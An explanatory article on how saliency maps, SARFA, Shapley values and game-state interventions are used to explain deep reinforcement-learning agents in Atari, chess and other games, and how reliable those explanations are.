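# Post-hoc explanation methods for deep reinforcement-learning agents and their reliability

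## Why a game-playing agent's moves need explaining

Deep reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a neural network learns to act by trial and error. The acting program, or agent, observes the state of its environment, picks an action and receives a number called the reward. Over millions of repetitions, a training algorithm adjusts the network so that its actions bring in more reward. Games suit this method because the score can serve as the reward. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Qing, Liu and colleagues, 2022) cites AlphaZero, which plays chess, Go and shogi, and OpenAI Five, which plays the team game Dota 2, as agents that outperformed professional players.

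A game-playing agent outputs a move without giving a reason for it. A spectator can ask a human player about an odd move, but the agent cannot answer such questions, and its network is a very large collection of unlabelled numbers. Researchers have therefore built methods that explain a trained agent's decisions. These explanations are called post-hoc because the methods are applied after training and play no part in how the agent decides. The problem is that a plausible but false explanation can look exactly like a true one.

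### From one screen to one move

The standard example is the deep Q-network, or DQN. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained a single network design on seven Atari 2600 games. It beat all previous programs on six of them and an expert human on three. The agent received only the picture, the changes in score, a signal when the game ended, and the list of joystick actions, with no description of the rules.

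In the racing game Enduro, each raw frame is 210 by 160 pixels in 128 colours. A preprocessing step turns it grey, shrinks it, and crops it to an 84-by-84-pixel square around the playing area. A still picture does not show which way a car is moving, so the program stacks the last four frames to make movement visible to the network (*Learning to Play*, a 2026 textbook on reinforcement learning and games). Two layers of small filters then scan the stack for local patterns, a layer of 256 units combines the results, and the last layer gives one number for each of the 4 to 18 actions available, depending on the game. With 18 actions, the network has roughly 680,000 adjustable weights, which is tiny by current standards but far too many for anyone to read.

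Each output number is a Q-value: the agent's estimate of the total future reward it will get if it takes that action in that state. The agent picks the action with the highest one. (During training it also picks at random some of the time, to find out what other actions do.) The emulator, a program that imitates the console, runs the game forward a few frames with that action, and the change in score comes back as the reward $r$. Training then nudges the Q-value of the chosen action towards

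$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

which is the reward just received plus the best Q-value on the next screen, $s'$. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. At 0.99, a common setting, a point that arrives 100 steps from now is worth about 0.37 of a point today.

Because scores differ widely between games, Mnih and colleagues counted every gain as +1 and every loss as −1 during training. In Space Invaders, the bonus ship that crosses the top of the screen is worth more points than an ordinary invader, but the agent received the same reward for hitting either. The explanation that the agent went for the ship because it is worth more would sound right to anyone who has played the game, but it would be false.

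An agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state. A DQN's policy is to take the action with the highest Q-value. Some other agents have no Q-values. *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a popular alternative, the actor-critic design, in which one network has two outputs. The first is a set of probabilities over the actions, from which the agent draws its move. The second is a single number, the state-value, which estimates how good the current state is.

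State-value and Q-value together give the advantage, which is how much better one action is than the situation in general. Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write it as $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$, where the state-value $V(s)$ is the average of the Q-values, weighted by how often the policy picks each action. Here is a case with invented numbers, for a driver with a car just ahead:

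| Action | Probability under the policy | Q-value | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steer left | 0.6 | 8 | +1.2 |
| Drive straight on | 0.1 | 2 | −4.8 |
| Steer right | 0.3 | 6 | −0.8 |

The state-value is 0.6 × 8 + 0.1 × 2 + 0.3 × 6 = 6.8, and subtracting it from each Q-value gives the last column. If the policy always took the best action, the state-value would be 8, steering left would have an advantage of zero, and the other two actions would have negative advantages. If the road were clear, the Q-values might be 9.0, 9.1 and 9.0, and every advantage would be close to zero. Wang and colleagues make the same point about Enduro, where the choice between left and right matters only when a collision is near. An account of why the situation is good therefore explains the 6.8, but not why the agent steered left, which depends on the gap between 8 and 6.

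### Why a photograph is easier

An image classifier takes one picture and gives one label. If the label is "cat", the evidence is somewhere in the picture, and marking the whiskers at least gives a possible reason for the label. Someone had also labelled every training photograph with the right answer.

The agent isn't told the correct move during training, and Mnih and colleagues stress that the reward for an action can arrive thousands of steps later. In Seaquest, another of their seven games, the player steers a submarine that has to surface for air. Steering up may score nothing at the time, but it keeps the submarine from being lost later. If the move works, that loss never appears on screen, so a heat map over the input can mark the oxygen gauge but not the loss that the move prevented.

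A move is also part of a longer stretch of play, and spectators readily credit the agent with a plan, but a DQN has no explicit plan to inspect. It is model-free, meaning it learns from samples of play without estimating how the game works, so it never simulates what would happen next. Any foresight it has is already contained in its Q-values. AlphaZero does search through future moves, which leaves lines of play to inspect, but its evaluation of each position it reaches is still a number produced by a network.

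There is very little to explain about some moves. On the clear road, a difference of 0.1 decides the action, so the best answer to "why straight on?" is that the choice hardly mattered. Other moves come down to chance. The agent in the table drives straight at the car in front one time in ten because it picks its moves at random from a set of probabilities, so an explanation that gave tactical reasons for that move would be worthless, however fluent.

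Qing and colleagues complain that many surveys sort methods for explaining agents into categories that come from research on classifiers and leave out rewards and policies. They also found no standard definition of explainability for agents and no standard way to evaluate it.

### Kinds of explanation, and what could prove one wrong

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) uses a distinction that carries over from classifier research, between post-hoc explanation and intrinsic, or built-in, explanation, where the model itself is readable. The usual example of an intrinsic explanation is a small decision tree, in which "if there is a car ahead and the left lane is free, steer left" is both the decision rule and the explanation. A post-hoc explanation can differ from how the agent actually decides. One post-hoc method, for instance, trains a readable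 surrogate, often a decision tree, to copy the network's choices, and Milani and colleagues note that the reader then understands the surrogate rather than the network. Reward decomposition, which splits the reward and with it the Q-value into named parts, is partly post-hoc and partly intrinsic, since the designer has to choose the parts before training starts.

An explanation can also be local, covering one move ("Why did it steer left?"), or global, covering the whole policy ("How does it drive?"). *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026), which covers more than 250 papers, adds an intermediate target, a particular sequence of play. This seems right for games, because spectators most often want to know what the agent was trying to do over the last ten seconds, and neither local nor global explanations cover that.

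The most important distinction here is between faithfulness (called fidelity in some papers), which is how closely an explanation matches what drives the agent, and plausibility, which is how convincing it seems to a person. The Space Invaders story above is plausible but unfaithful. Some methods produce such stories by design. Milani and colleagues describe systems that learn from pairs of actions and explanations supplied by people, then generate similar sentences for an agent's moves. If the generator receives only the screen and the action, it will produce the same sentence for two agents with different networks that make the same move on the same screen, so the sentence cannot be about either network. Milani and colleagues warn that such rationalizations may increase people's trust without giving them a sound reason for it.

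Readers can catch an unfaithful explanation only if it is falsifiable. In practice, this means it must predict how the agent will respond to a specific change in the situation. "The agent was looking at the car" predicts very little about how the agent would respond to such a change.

Wang and colleagues built a network that computes the state-value and the advantages in two separate streams. For each stream they made a saliency map, a heat map that marks the parts of the input to which the output is most sensitive. They concluded from the maps that the value stream attends to the road, especially the horizon where new cars appear, and to the score. They wrote that the advantage stream attends only when a car is immediately in front, "so as to avoid collisions".

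The claim about the car in front is easy to test. If the car is removed and the game redraws the road normally, the advantages should become nearly equal. If they stay as far apart as before, the claim is wrong. The claim about avoiding collisions is harder to test, because the same saliency map would appear if the stream reacted to any car-shaped patch near the bottom of the screen. One could check this by placing a car equally close but in a lane where it poses no threat. If the stream responds to the risk of collision, the advantages should stay nearly equal. Without such an experiment, the purpose is only the researchers' interpretation of the map. According to Milani and colleagues' survey, most claims drawn from saliency maps have been untested interpretations of this kind.

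### Why the military paid for the research

A military staff planning a mission draws up several candidate plans, known as courses of action, compares them, and has to defend its choice to a commander. An agent that wins a strategy game produces something similar, since it gives orders to units over time and estimates how well they will turn out. Military researchers have therefore proposed using such agents to generate courses of action, and some have built explanation tools into combat simulators. But a planner who is asked why the plan uses a particular flank can't justify the choice by saying it had the higher Q-value, which is only the agent's estimate of future reward, and a failed mission can't be restarted like a game.

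Much of the money came from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US Department of Defense. Milani and colleagues trace the surge of interest in explaining reinforcement learning to DARPA's Explainable AI programme. In its August 2016 call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, DARPA sought new machine-learning techniques that would let users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems while keeping a high level of performance. One track covered data analysis for intelligence analysts, and the other covered autonomy. For the autonomy track, DARPA wanted test problems in which reinforcement learning produces the decision policy of a simulated autonomous system. Its example user was a test operator who has to decide how and when to use the system in future missions, so it wanted explanations of the higher-level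 decisions the operator manages rather than of low-level motor control.

DARPA's explainable AI programme ran on a four-year schedule from May 2017 to May 2021, with 18 months of demonstrations on the teams' own problems followed by 30 months of government evaluation. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Frequently Asked Questions* (2016) put each team's expected budget at about $800,000 to $2 million a year. At those rates, the eleven teams that built explainable systems would have received about $35 million to $88 million in total, though this estimate is based on a forecast, not actual spending. Six of the eleven worked on autonomy. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2017), a set of slides by the programme's manager, lists Oregon State University, the Palo Alto Research Center and Carnegie Mellon University as working only on autonomy, and Berkeley, UCLA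 and the company Charles River Analytics as working on both of the programme's tracks. Games were common test problems. According to Gunning and Aha's *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Charles River Analytics had demonstrated its method on the Atari game Amidar and was moving on to StarCraft II, a real-time war game, while Oregon State had built its own strategy game engine. The Palo Alto team worked on simulated drones.

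DARPA's idea of a good explanation centred on the person receiving it. The call suggested using story generation to "rationalize" plausible explanations of a system's reasoning, and the agency told applicants that an explanation had to give an understandable rationale but did not need to persuade the user that it was correct. Gunning and Aha list the planned measures of effectiveness: the quality of the explanation against set criteria, the user's satisfaction, the user's understanding of the system, performance on the task, and appropriate trust. By July 2021, Turek's *Explainable AI (XAI)* had reported user studies with a total of 12,700 participants, which provided a lot of evidence about users. The test of understanding comes closest to measuring faithfulness, but it measures whether users can predict what the system will do in a new situation, without checking whether the explanation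 matches the network.

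## How saliency maps are computed for an agent

To make a saliency map, a researcher changes the input and records the effect on the output, or calculates the effect of a very small change. Each part of the screen gets a score, which the map shows as a colour. An agent's network has several outputs, and a patch of screen can strongly affect one and have no effect on another. The methods produce different maps largely because they measure different outputs.

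### Working backwards through the network

The first saliency maps for agents used gradients. Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, write out the calculation for a DQN. Close to a given screen $s_0$, they treat the Q-value of action $a$ as a straight-line function of the pixels:

$$Q(s,a) \approx w^{\top}s + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial Q(s,a)}{\partial s}\right|_{s_0}$$

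The vector $w$ has one entry per pixel. An entry of 0.3 means that brightening the pixel by a tiny amount raises the Q-value by 0.3 times that amount. Maps often show only the size of each entry, not its sign. The derivatives of several outputs form a table called the Jacobian, which gives "Jacobian maps" their name. These maps are easy to compute because training software already computes derivatives and one backward pass through the network scores every pixel.

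The Enduro maps by Wang and colleagues are Jacobian maps. *Robust Dual View Deep Agent* (2018) applied the same calculation to an agent in a shooting game. The maps were bright around the monster, which the paper presented as a sign that the network had learned something reasonable.

A gradient measures only the effect of tiny changes to the input. Suppose a Q-value rises one for one with a pixel's brightness up to 0.5 and then stays flat. At a brightness of 0.9 the gradient is zero, so the pixel looks irrelevant, although blacking it out would lower the Q-value by 0.5. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) add in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* that the small change with the largest effect on the output may have no physical meaning in the game. The maps are also hard to read. In the map for a Ms. Pac-Man screen where the agent went right, Iyer and colleagues could see roughly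 which area mattered but not which objects.

Layer-wise relevance propagation also runs backwards through the network, but it uses the numbers from the actual calculation instead of derivatives. It starts with the Q-value of the chosen action and shares it out among the units of the layer below, in proportion to what each contributed. In its basic form, the relevance $R_i$ of unit $i$ is

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k a_k w_{kj}} R_j$$

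where $a_i$ is the unit's activation and $w_{ij}$ is the weight of its connection to unit $j$ in the layer above. If a unit has a relevance of 6 and received 4 from one input and 2 from another, it passes 4 and 2 back to them. Repeating this down to the pixels gives a map whose scores add up to roughly the original Q-value. Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, list earlier work that used maps of this family on agents.

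The Enduro driver's Q-value for steering left was 8, of which 6.8 was the state-value. A saliency map that divides up the full 8 therefore mostly reflects the driver's situation rather than its choice to steer left.

### Blurring one patch at a time

Gradients and relevance propagation need access to the network's internals, whereas perturbation methods only need to feed the agent an altered screen and read its outputs. The best-known perturbation method for Atari is the blur method of Greydanus and colleagues, who thought Jacobian maps were generally poor and wanted to change the picture in a way that a person could understand.

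Their agents were actor-critic networks with a memory that carries information from one frame to the next. To score the point $(i,j)$ on the current frame $I$, they first make a blurred copy $A$ of the whole frame, then mix the two:

$$I' = I \odot (1-M) + A \odot M$$

Here $\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel, and $M$ is a mask that is strongest at $(i,j)$ and fades to nothing within several pixels. The result is the original frame with one soft smudge. They run the network on both versions and compute

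$$S_\pi = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \pi_u(I) - \pi_u(I') \rVert^2$$

where $\pi_u$ is the list of logits, the raw scores for the actions before the network turns them into probabilities. In words, the score is half the sum of the squared changes in all the action scores. A separate map for the state-value uses half the squared change in that one number. On an 80-by-80 frame they place a smudge at every fifth pixel in each direction, which makes 256 altered frames for each moment of play. They then enlarge the grid of scores and lay it over the game, in blue for the policy and red for the state-value.

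Greydanus and colleagues used the resulting videos to describe the strategies of agents that played well. Their Pong agent beat the built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot the opponent could not return. As the ball approached, the blue map showed almost nothing except the agent's own paddle, not even the ball. They concluded that the agent had learned a precise routine that works because the game is fully predictable. Before seeing the map, they had supposed from watching ordinary play that the agent lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top. A simpler possibility is that the agent could predict the ball's path from its memory of earlier frames, which the method leaves intact because it blurs only the latest one.

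Their best-known reading concerns Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Strong agents often dig a tunnel through one side, and the ball then bounces around above the wall and scores quickly. In one game, the red map showed little at first, but 20 frames later it lit up at the far left of the wall and stayed lit for the next 70 frames. Greydanus and colleagues interpreted this to mean that the agent switches into and out of a "tunneling mode" within a single frame. However, when *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) moved the tunnel sideways, the bright spot did not move with it.

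They also tested the maps in a case where they knew what the maps should show. They added a row of "hint pixels" at the top of the screen, whose brightness indicated the move an expert agent was most likely to make, and trained new agents to copy the expert. One group could use the hints, while a control group saw random values in the same place and had to rely on the game itself. After three million frames, every agent scored at or above the human baseline, and the researchers could not tell the two groups apart by their play. The maps clearly distinguished the groups in all three games, because those of the agents trained with hints were bright at the hint pixels.

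Thirty-one students watched a cheating agent and a control agent play Breakout, first without saliency maps and then with them. The share who picked the control agent as the more robust rose from 35.5% to 58.1%. Some of the gain could have come from a second viewing, but in their comments the students generally attributed it to the cheating agent's attention to "the green dots". The result is good evidence that the blur method can find a region an agent relies on heavily. It is much weaker support for the Breakout story, which is about what the agent was trying to do.

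The maps also helped find faults. They showed that several half-trained Ms. Pac-Man agents reacted to the corridors but not to the ghosts. Greydanus and colleagues then checked the reward function and found that it gave no penalty for being caught by a ghost, which probably explains why the agents ignored them.

### Measuring only the chosen action

The blur formula adds up the changes for all actions, including those the agent did not take. An older and simpler method, occlusion sensitivity, comes from image classification. It slides a square of a single colour, often black, across the screen and records how far the Q-value of the chosen action falls:

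$$S = q(I) - q(I')$$

Huber and colleagues write it as $1 - q(I')$, which produces the same map once the scores are rescaled.

Iyer and colleagues use the same subtraction but hide whole objects instead of squares. Their program finds each object by comparing the screen with stored pictures of ghosts, pellets and so on, then paints over it in the background colour. If $s_o$ is the screen without object $o$, the object's score is

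$$w = Q(s,a) - Q(s_o,a)$$

They keep the sign of each score, so a positive score marks a "good" object, whose removal lowers the Q-value, and a negative score marks a "bad" one. If removing the car from the Enduro example changes the Q-values for left, straight on and right from 8, 2 and 6 to 9.0, 9.1 and 9.0, the car scores 8 − 9 = −1 for steering left, which correctly makes it a bad object, and −3 for steering right. The agent prefers left to right because of the difference between these two scores, but a map for steering left shows only the −1.

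Iyer and colleagues recruited 40 participants at the University of Pittsburgh to test whether people could use the maps. Participants saw a clip of Ms. Pac-Man with a set of maps and judged whether the two belonged together. They were right 61% of the time. They then predicted the agent's next move. Those who saw maps got 58.0% right and those who saw ordinary screenshots got 56.5%, a difference that was not significant. The maps did help on some screens. On one, 75% of the screenshot group expected the agent to turn left for a cherry, while 60% of the map group correctly expected it to continue down towards the pellets. On another screen, the screenshot group did better.

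Two general-purpose methods, RISE and LIME, hide many parts of the screen at once. RISE multiplies the screen by $N$ random masks $M_1, \dots, M_N$, each built to leave a fraction $p$ of it visible, and scores pixel $\lambda$ as

$$S(\lambda) = \frac{1}{pN}\sum_{i=1}^{N} q(I \odot M_i)\,M_i(\lambda)$$

One method hides parts of the screen with different masks and scores each pixel by roughly the average Q-value over the masks that left it visible. LIME divides the screen into patches of similar pixels, blacks out different combinations of patches, and fits a simple model that predicts the agent's output from which patches are visible. The model's weights are the patches' scores.

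### SARFA and the chess puzzles

*Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) argues that the blur and object-masking formulas highlight things irrelevant to the move. In its chess example, White moves a bishop to b6 and traps Black's rook and queen. White's queen plays no part in the tactic, but removing it changes the value of every move, so the older formulas mark it as important.

The same problem arises in an invented example where an agent's outputs for three actions are (2, 1, 0), so it prefers the first. Hiding patch A changes the outputs to (1, 1, 0), and hiding patch B changes them to (1, 0, −1). Under the blur formula, A scores ½ × 1² = 0.5 and B scores ½ × (1² + 1² + 1²) = 1.5, even though hiding B lowers all three outputs equally and so leaves the action probabilities unchanged. Occlusion doesn't distinguish the patches either, because hiding each one lowers the chosen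 action's output by 1.

Puri and colleagues' method, SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), first converts the outputs into shares that add up to 1, using the softmax function:

$$P(s,\hat a) = \frac{e^{Q(s,\hat a)}}{\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}}, \qquad \Delta p = P(s,\hat a) - P(s',\hat a)$$

Here $\hat a$ is the chosen action, $s$ is the original state and $s'$ is the altered one. A change that affects every action equally leaves $\Delta p$ at zero. The method then removes the chosen action, recalculates the shares of the remaining actions, and measures how far those have shifted with the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The final score combines the two:

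$$K = \frac{1}{1+D_{KL}}, \qquad S = \frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K+\Delta p}$$

$K$ is 1 when the other actions keep their relative standing and shrinks towards 0 as that standing changes. $S$ is a harmonic mean, so it is low if either input is low.

Hiding patch A lowers the first action's share from 0.665 to 0.422, so $\Delta p$ is 0.243. The other two actions stand at (1, 0) before and after, so $D_{KL}$ is 0 and $K$ is 1. The score is 2 × 0.243 / 1.243, or about 0.39. Patch B has a $\Delta p$ of 0 and scores 0. (The appendix by Huber and colleagues defines $K$ as the divergence itself. With that definition patch A would also score 0, and disturbing the other actions would raise a patch's score instead of lowering it.)

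Neither patch shows the effect of $K$, so we add a third, patch C. Hiding it changes the outputs to (2, 3, 0), so the chosen action keeps its value but the second action now has a higher one.

| Hidden patch | Outputs | Share of first action | Blur formula | Occlusion | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1, 0) | 0.67 | | | |
| A | (1, 1, 0) | 0.42 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.39 |
| B | (1, 0, −1) | 0.67 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |
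| C | (2, 3, 0) | 0.26 | 2 | 0 | 0.55 |

Puri and colleagues intended $K$ to give patches like C low scores. In their chess position, removing a black pawn makes a different bishop move more attractive without affecting the move played, and they say the pawn should not count. Yet C gets the highest SARFA score of the three, because $K$ falls only to 0.85. $K$ can lower the score more in chess, where there are many more alternative moves. With 30 equally good alternatives, raising one of them far above the rest would lower $K$ to about 0.23 and keep the score below 0.4.

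It is also debatable whether C should score low. Hiding C would make the agent switch to the second action, so C could reasonably explain why it preferred the first.

The softmax step also has a drawback, because it makes the saliency scores depend on the scale of the rewards. A DQN never turns its Q-values into shares, so the shares are computed only for the map. If every output in the example were ten times smaller, the agent would make the same choice, but patch A would score about 0.04 instead of 0.39.

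For their main test, Puri and colleagues gave 15 chess puzzles to 40 players rated between 1600 and 2000, roughly the level of a good club player. Each puzzle came either without a saliency map or with one from one of three methods.

| Map shown | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.67% | 77.53 seconds |
| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.02 seconds |
| Greydanus and colleagues | 40.84% | 70.95 seconds |
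| Iyer and colleagues | 24.60% | 102.26 seconds |

SARFA maps helped, but the other two kinds did considerably worse than no map. (In the text, Puri and colleagues describe the object-masking maps as marginally better than no map, which is inconsistent with these figures.) The researchers also asked three experts rated above 2200 to mark the important pieces in 100 puzzles. SARFA's ranking of the pieces matched the experts' choices with a score of 0.92, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score stayed at 0.92 when the researchers removed a piece that the experts had marked as unimportant and drew the maps again.

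These are strong results for a teaching aid but weaker evidence of faithfulness, because a map that highlights the pieces involved in the right move would help a player even if the program had found the move in some other way. Huber and colleagues make the same objection to the expert comparison, which measures agreement with human reasoning. The chess experiments also used Stockfish 10, which searches through future moves and scores positions with hand-made rules, rather than a trained network. Puri and colleagues did produce maps for trained networks that play Go, chess and Atari, but only as illustrations.

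### Shapley values and three different questions

Hiding one thing at a time fails when the screen contains the same information twice. If either of two clues is enough for the agent to choose its move, hiding one changes nothing, and both score zero. Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, deal with this by trying every combination. If $F$ is the set of players and $v(C)$ is what a group $C$ achieves together, player $i$ gets

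$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{C \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(|F|-|C|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\bigr]$$

A player's Shapley value is the average amount that the player adds when joining the group, taken over every order in which the players could join. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, give the example of a parliament with parties of 49, 49 and 2 members. Any two parties have a majority and no party has one alone, so each gets a Shapley value of one third. Shapley values are the only way of sharing credit that meets a short list of fairness conditions, including that the shares add up to the whole and that a player who never adds anything gets nothing.

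For an agent, the players are the features of the state, such as the squares of a board. It is less obvious what $v$ should measure. Several earlier studies had run SHAP, a standard Shapley package, on an agent's policy or state-value. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023) argued in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* that neither calculation shows which features help the agent perform well. Their 2025 paper separates three targets: behaviour (the probability of the action), outcome (the return the agent gets) and prediction (an estimate of that return).

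Their example is a car that follows road signs, each showing an arrow and a distance. The first sign reads "right, 10 miles", although both turns lead to the destination by equally long routes. The second reads "left, 2 miles", and a wrong turn there ends the trip. Every move costs 1 point and arriving earns 10, so the return is 8 from the first junction and 9 from the second. The arrow and the distance each get the following credit:

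| Junction | Behaviour | Outcome | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (right, 10 miles) | +0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Second (left, 2 miles) | +0.25 | +2.5 | +0.25 |

At the first junction, the sign makes the car turn right but does not affect the result, so its outcome score is zero. At the second, a car that could not see the sign would guess, and its expected return would be 4, the average of 9 and −1. Seeing the sign is therefore worth 5 points, or 2.5 for each feature. The prediction scores reflect only that 8 is below the average of 8.5 and 9 is above it.

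The difference is clearer in noughts and crosses. Against a perfect opponent, an agent that also plays perfectly always draws, so its predicted return is zero in every position and every square gets a prediction score of zero. When the opponent has two marks in a row and the agent must block or lose, the outcome scores pick out those two squares but the prediction scores don't. By this standard, the red maps of Greydanus and colleagues concern prediction and the blue ones concern behaviour. Neither shows which parts of the screen the agent needs to score well.

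Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning*, instead explain the difference between the Q-values of two actions. For the driver in Enduro, their method would divide the gap of 2 between steering left and steering right among the features. They tested it on small problems such as FrozenLake and Taxi, in which an agent moves around a grid.

This work typically uses small problems because the number of feature combinations doubles with each added feature. The 2025 paper by Beechey and colleagues describes Minesweeper on a 4-by-4 board, with 16 features and 65,536 combinations, as the practical limit for exact calculation. A DQN's input has 28,224 pixel values, so the number of combinations has about 8,500 digits. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) avoids the exact calculation by training additional networks to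 estimate the Shapley values. The resulting explanation is approximate and depends on those networks as well as the agent's own.

### Screens that never occur in play

To calculate a Shapley value, one must decide what the agent would do if it could not see a feature. Beechey and colleagues average over the states the agent actually visits that match the features still visible. In the road-sign example, 10 miles always appears with a right arrow, so the distance alone is enough to work out the turn. The distance therefore gets half the credit for behaviour, even though the car follows only the arrows.

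The alternative is to fill in the hidden feature at random, regardless of the other features. In this example, that correctly gives the arrow all the credit, but it tests the car on signs it never meets, such as "right, 2 miles". Beechey and colleagues warn that an agent's response to an impossible state can't be interpreted.

The same warning applies to every method that blurs or masks the screen. The Pong agent never saw a blurred ball in training, so it has not learned to treat the blur as uncertainty about the ball's position, which is how Greydanus and colleagues interpret it. The agent might instead respond as if there were no ball, or in some way that has no meaning in the game. Beechey and colleagues similarly argue that, without special training, an agent has no reason to treat a fixed placeholder for hidden features as missing information.

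Huber and colleagues point out that black patches are close to the background colour in most Atari games. A black patch over the wall in Breakout looks much like a gap in the bricks, so an agent that reacts to it may be reacting to what looks like a new tunnel. They also found in their benchmark that the fidelity of a map depended on the type of perturbation. Puri and colleagues acknowledge that their method can create invalid states, for example by removing the paddle from Pong. In chess, they had to prevent it from removing the kings.

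A bright spot on one of these maps shows that the network reacted to an altered picture, but the agent might not react the same way to anything that can happen in the game. Moving the ball within the game and letting the emulator redraw the screen produces a normal-looking frame, and the agent's response to that frame is much easier to interpret.

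## Testing saliency claims by changing the game

Researchers who read saliency maps have seldom run that kind of test. *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, by Akanksha Atrey, Kaleigh Clary and David Jensen, surveyed 90 papers that cited the original descriptions of gradient maps, blur maps, object maps and maps of attention weights (numbers inside some networks that set how much each part of the input contributes to the next step of the calculation). Eleven of the papers used a map as evidence about an agent's behaviour, making 46 claims in total. All 46 treated a bright area as what the agent was focusing on. Forty also inferred an explanation of the behaviour, and only three came with any further experiment.

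Annasamy and Sycara suspected from their maps that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised positions, so they put an extra pellet beside a route it had followed in training. The agent kept to the route and left the pellet. In Space Invaders, they turned a formation of ships upside down, and the agent kept shooting from the left and failed to clear them. Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal suspected that a Seaquest agent had not learned to surface for air. In the several games they watched, it died mainly from suffocation.

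All three of these claims were about a weakness. The claims that an agent had a skill went untested, including Wang and colleagues' claim about avoiding collisions in Enduro. Another Enduro agent supposedly "celebrates in advance", a claim based on the bright area of the saliency map moving from the cars to the mileage board when 13 cars were left to pass.

Some of the claims would be hard to test. Zahavy, Ben-Zrihem and Mannor wrote that a Seaquest saliency map showed a diver being noticed but "misunderstood as an enemy and being shot at". Counting how often the agent fires at divers wouldn't test this, because an agent that fires at everything would get the same count without mistaking divers for enemies. Atrey and colleagues use this claim as their example of an unfalsifiable one.

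This habit has continued since the survey. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (2026) splits a simulated flight into phases and interprets high saliency on the target as a sign of the agent's "precision and intent". Precision can be measured, but testing for intent would require at least moving the target late in the flight and checking whether the aircraft follows it.

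### Turning a story into a prediction

Atrey and colleagues recommend writing every claim in a fixed form:

*{concept} is salient ⟹ the agent has learned {representation}, resulting in {behaviour}.*

The form separates what is on the map from what the researcher has added to it. They wrote three claims this way after watching many games with the maps switched on:

| Salient concept | Supposed representation | Supposed behaviour |
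|---|---|---|
| Bricks in Breakout | A partly finished tunnel | Moves the paddle to hit the ball towards the tunnel |
| Displayed score in Amidar | The score as a guide to the board | Follows similar successful paths in each game |
| Enemy in Amidar | Enemies that are close | Avoids collisions |

(Amidar is a maze game like Pac-Man, in which the player has to walk along every passage without meeting an enemy.)

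Researchers test a saliency claim by changing the pixels or the game state and looking at the map again. Atrey and colleagues distinguish three kinds of change. A distortion, such as blurring, alters the pixels but not the game. Most saliency methods use distortions. A semantics-preserving intervention alters the game state but keeps the concept in question intact. For example, mirroring the whole Breakout board moves a tunnel from left to right, but it is still a tunnel. A fat-hand intervention alters the game state and accidentally disturbs the concept too, like a finger so thick that it presses two keys. Their example is teleporting the player to another part of the maze.

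The second kind is the useful one, but the standard Atari emulator makes it difficult because it runs the original program and gives researchers only the picture and 1,024 bits of unlabelled memory. *ToyBox* (Foley, Tosch and colleagues, 2018) rewrote Atari games from scratch so that a researcher can pause a game, export its state, edit it and resume play. *Toybox* (Tosch, Clary and colleagues, 2019) lists Breakout, Amidar and Space Invaders as the games then in the collection. The copies aren't exact, because the original source code is not available. As a check, the team trained ten agents with each of three algorithms on both versions, and the agents' scores and rankings were roughly the same in Breakout and Amidar.

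For the three experiments, Atrey and colleagues trained agents with A2C, a version of the actor-critic design, for 40 million iterations. They measured an object's saliency as the average brightness of the saliency map in a box around the object, and repeated each experiment with gradient, blur and object maps.

### Moving the tunnel in Breakout

Greydanus and colleagues found that a Breakout saliency map was bright where the agent was digging a tunnel. If the brightness means that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels, it should follow the tunnel when the tunnel moves. Atrey and colleagues tested this by shifting the whole wall of bricks sideways in a frame with a bright tunnel. The tunnel became dimmer when the wall moved left and brighter when it moved right. The paddle was on the right, so the brightness might have depended on the tunnel's distance from the paddle. To check, they moved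 the ball and paddle to the far left, and in another test they mirrored the ball, paddle and bricks together. The original pattern did not reappear in either case. They present this result as pictures, without a statistical test.

They conclude that the tunnel and the brightness were both tied to a location on the screen. The bright spot appeared after the tunnel, but this did not mean that the tunnel caused the brightness.

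Foley and colleagues had already tested tunnelling without using saliency maps. They trained two Breakout agents with the PPO algorithm, one for 10 million steps and one for 50 million. The second averaged 777 points out of a possible 864. In 30 trials for each brick, they removed the rest of its column, leaving a tunnel one hit short of completion, and timed how long the agent took to hit that brick. An agent that aims at tunnels should finish a nearly complete one quickly wherever it is. But whatever the board looked like, the first agent sent the ball to the right side and the second sent it to the centre column. The median time to hit the last brick ranged from 17 to 400 steps. Foley and colleagues concluded that the agents were good at making only one specific tunnel.

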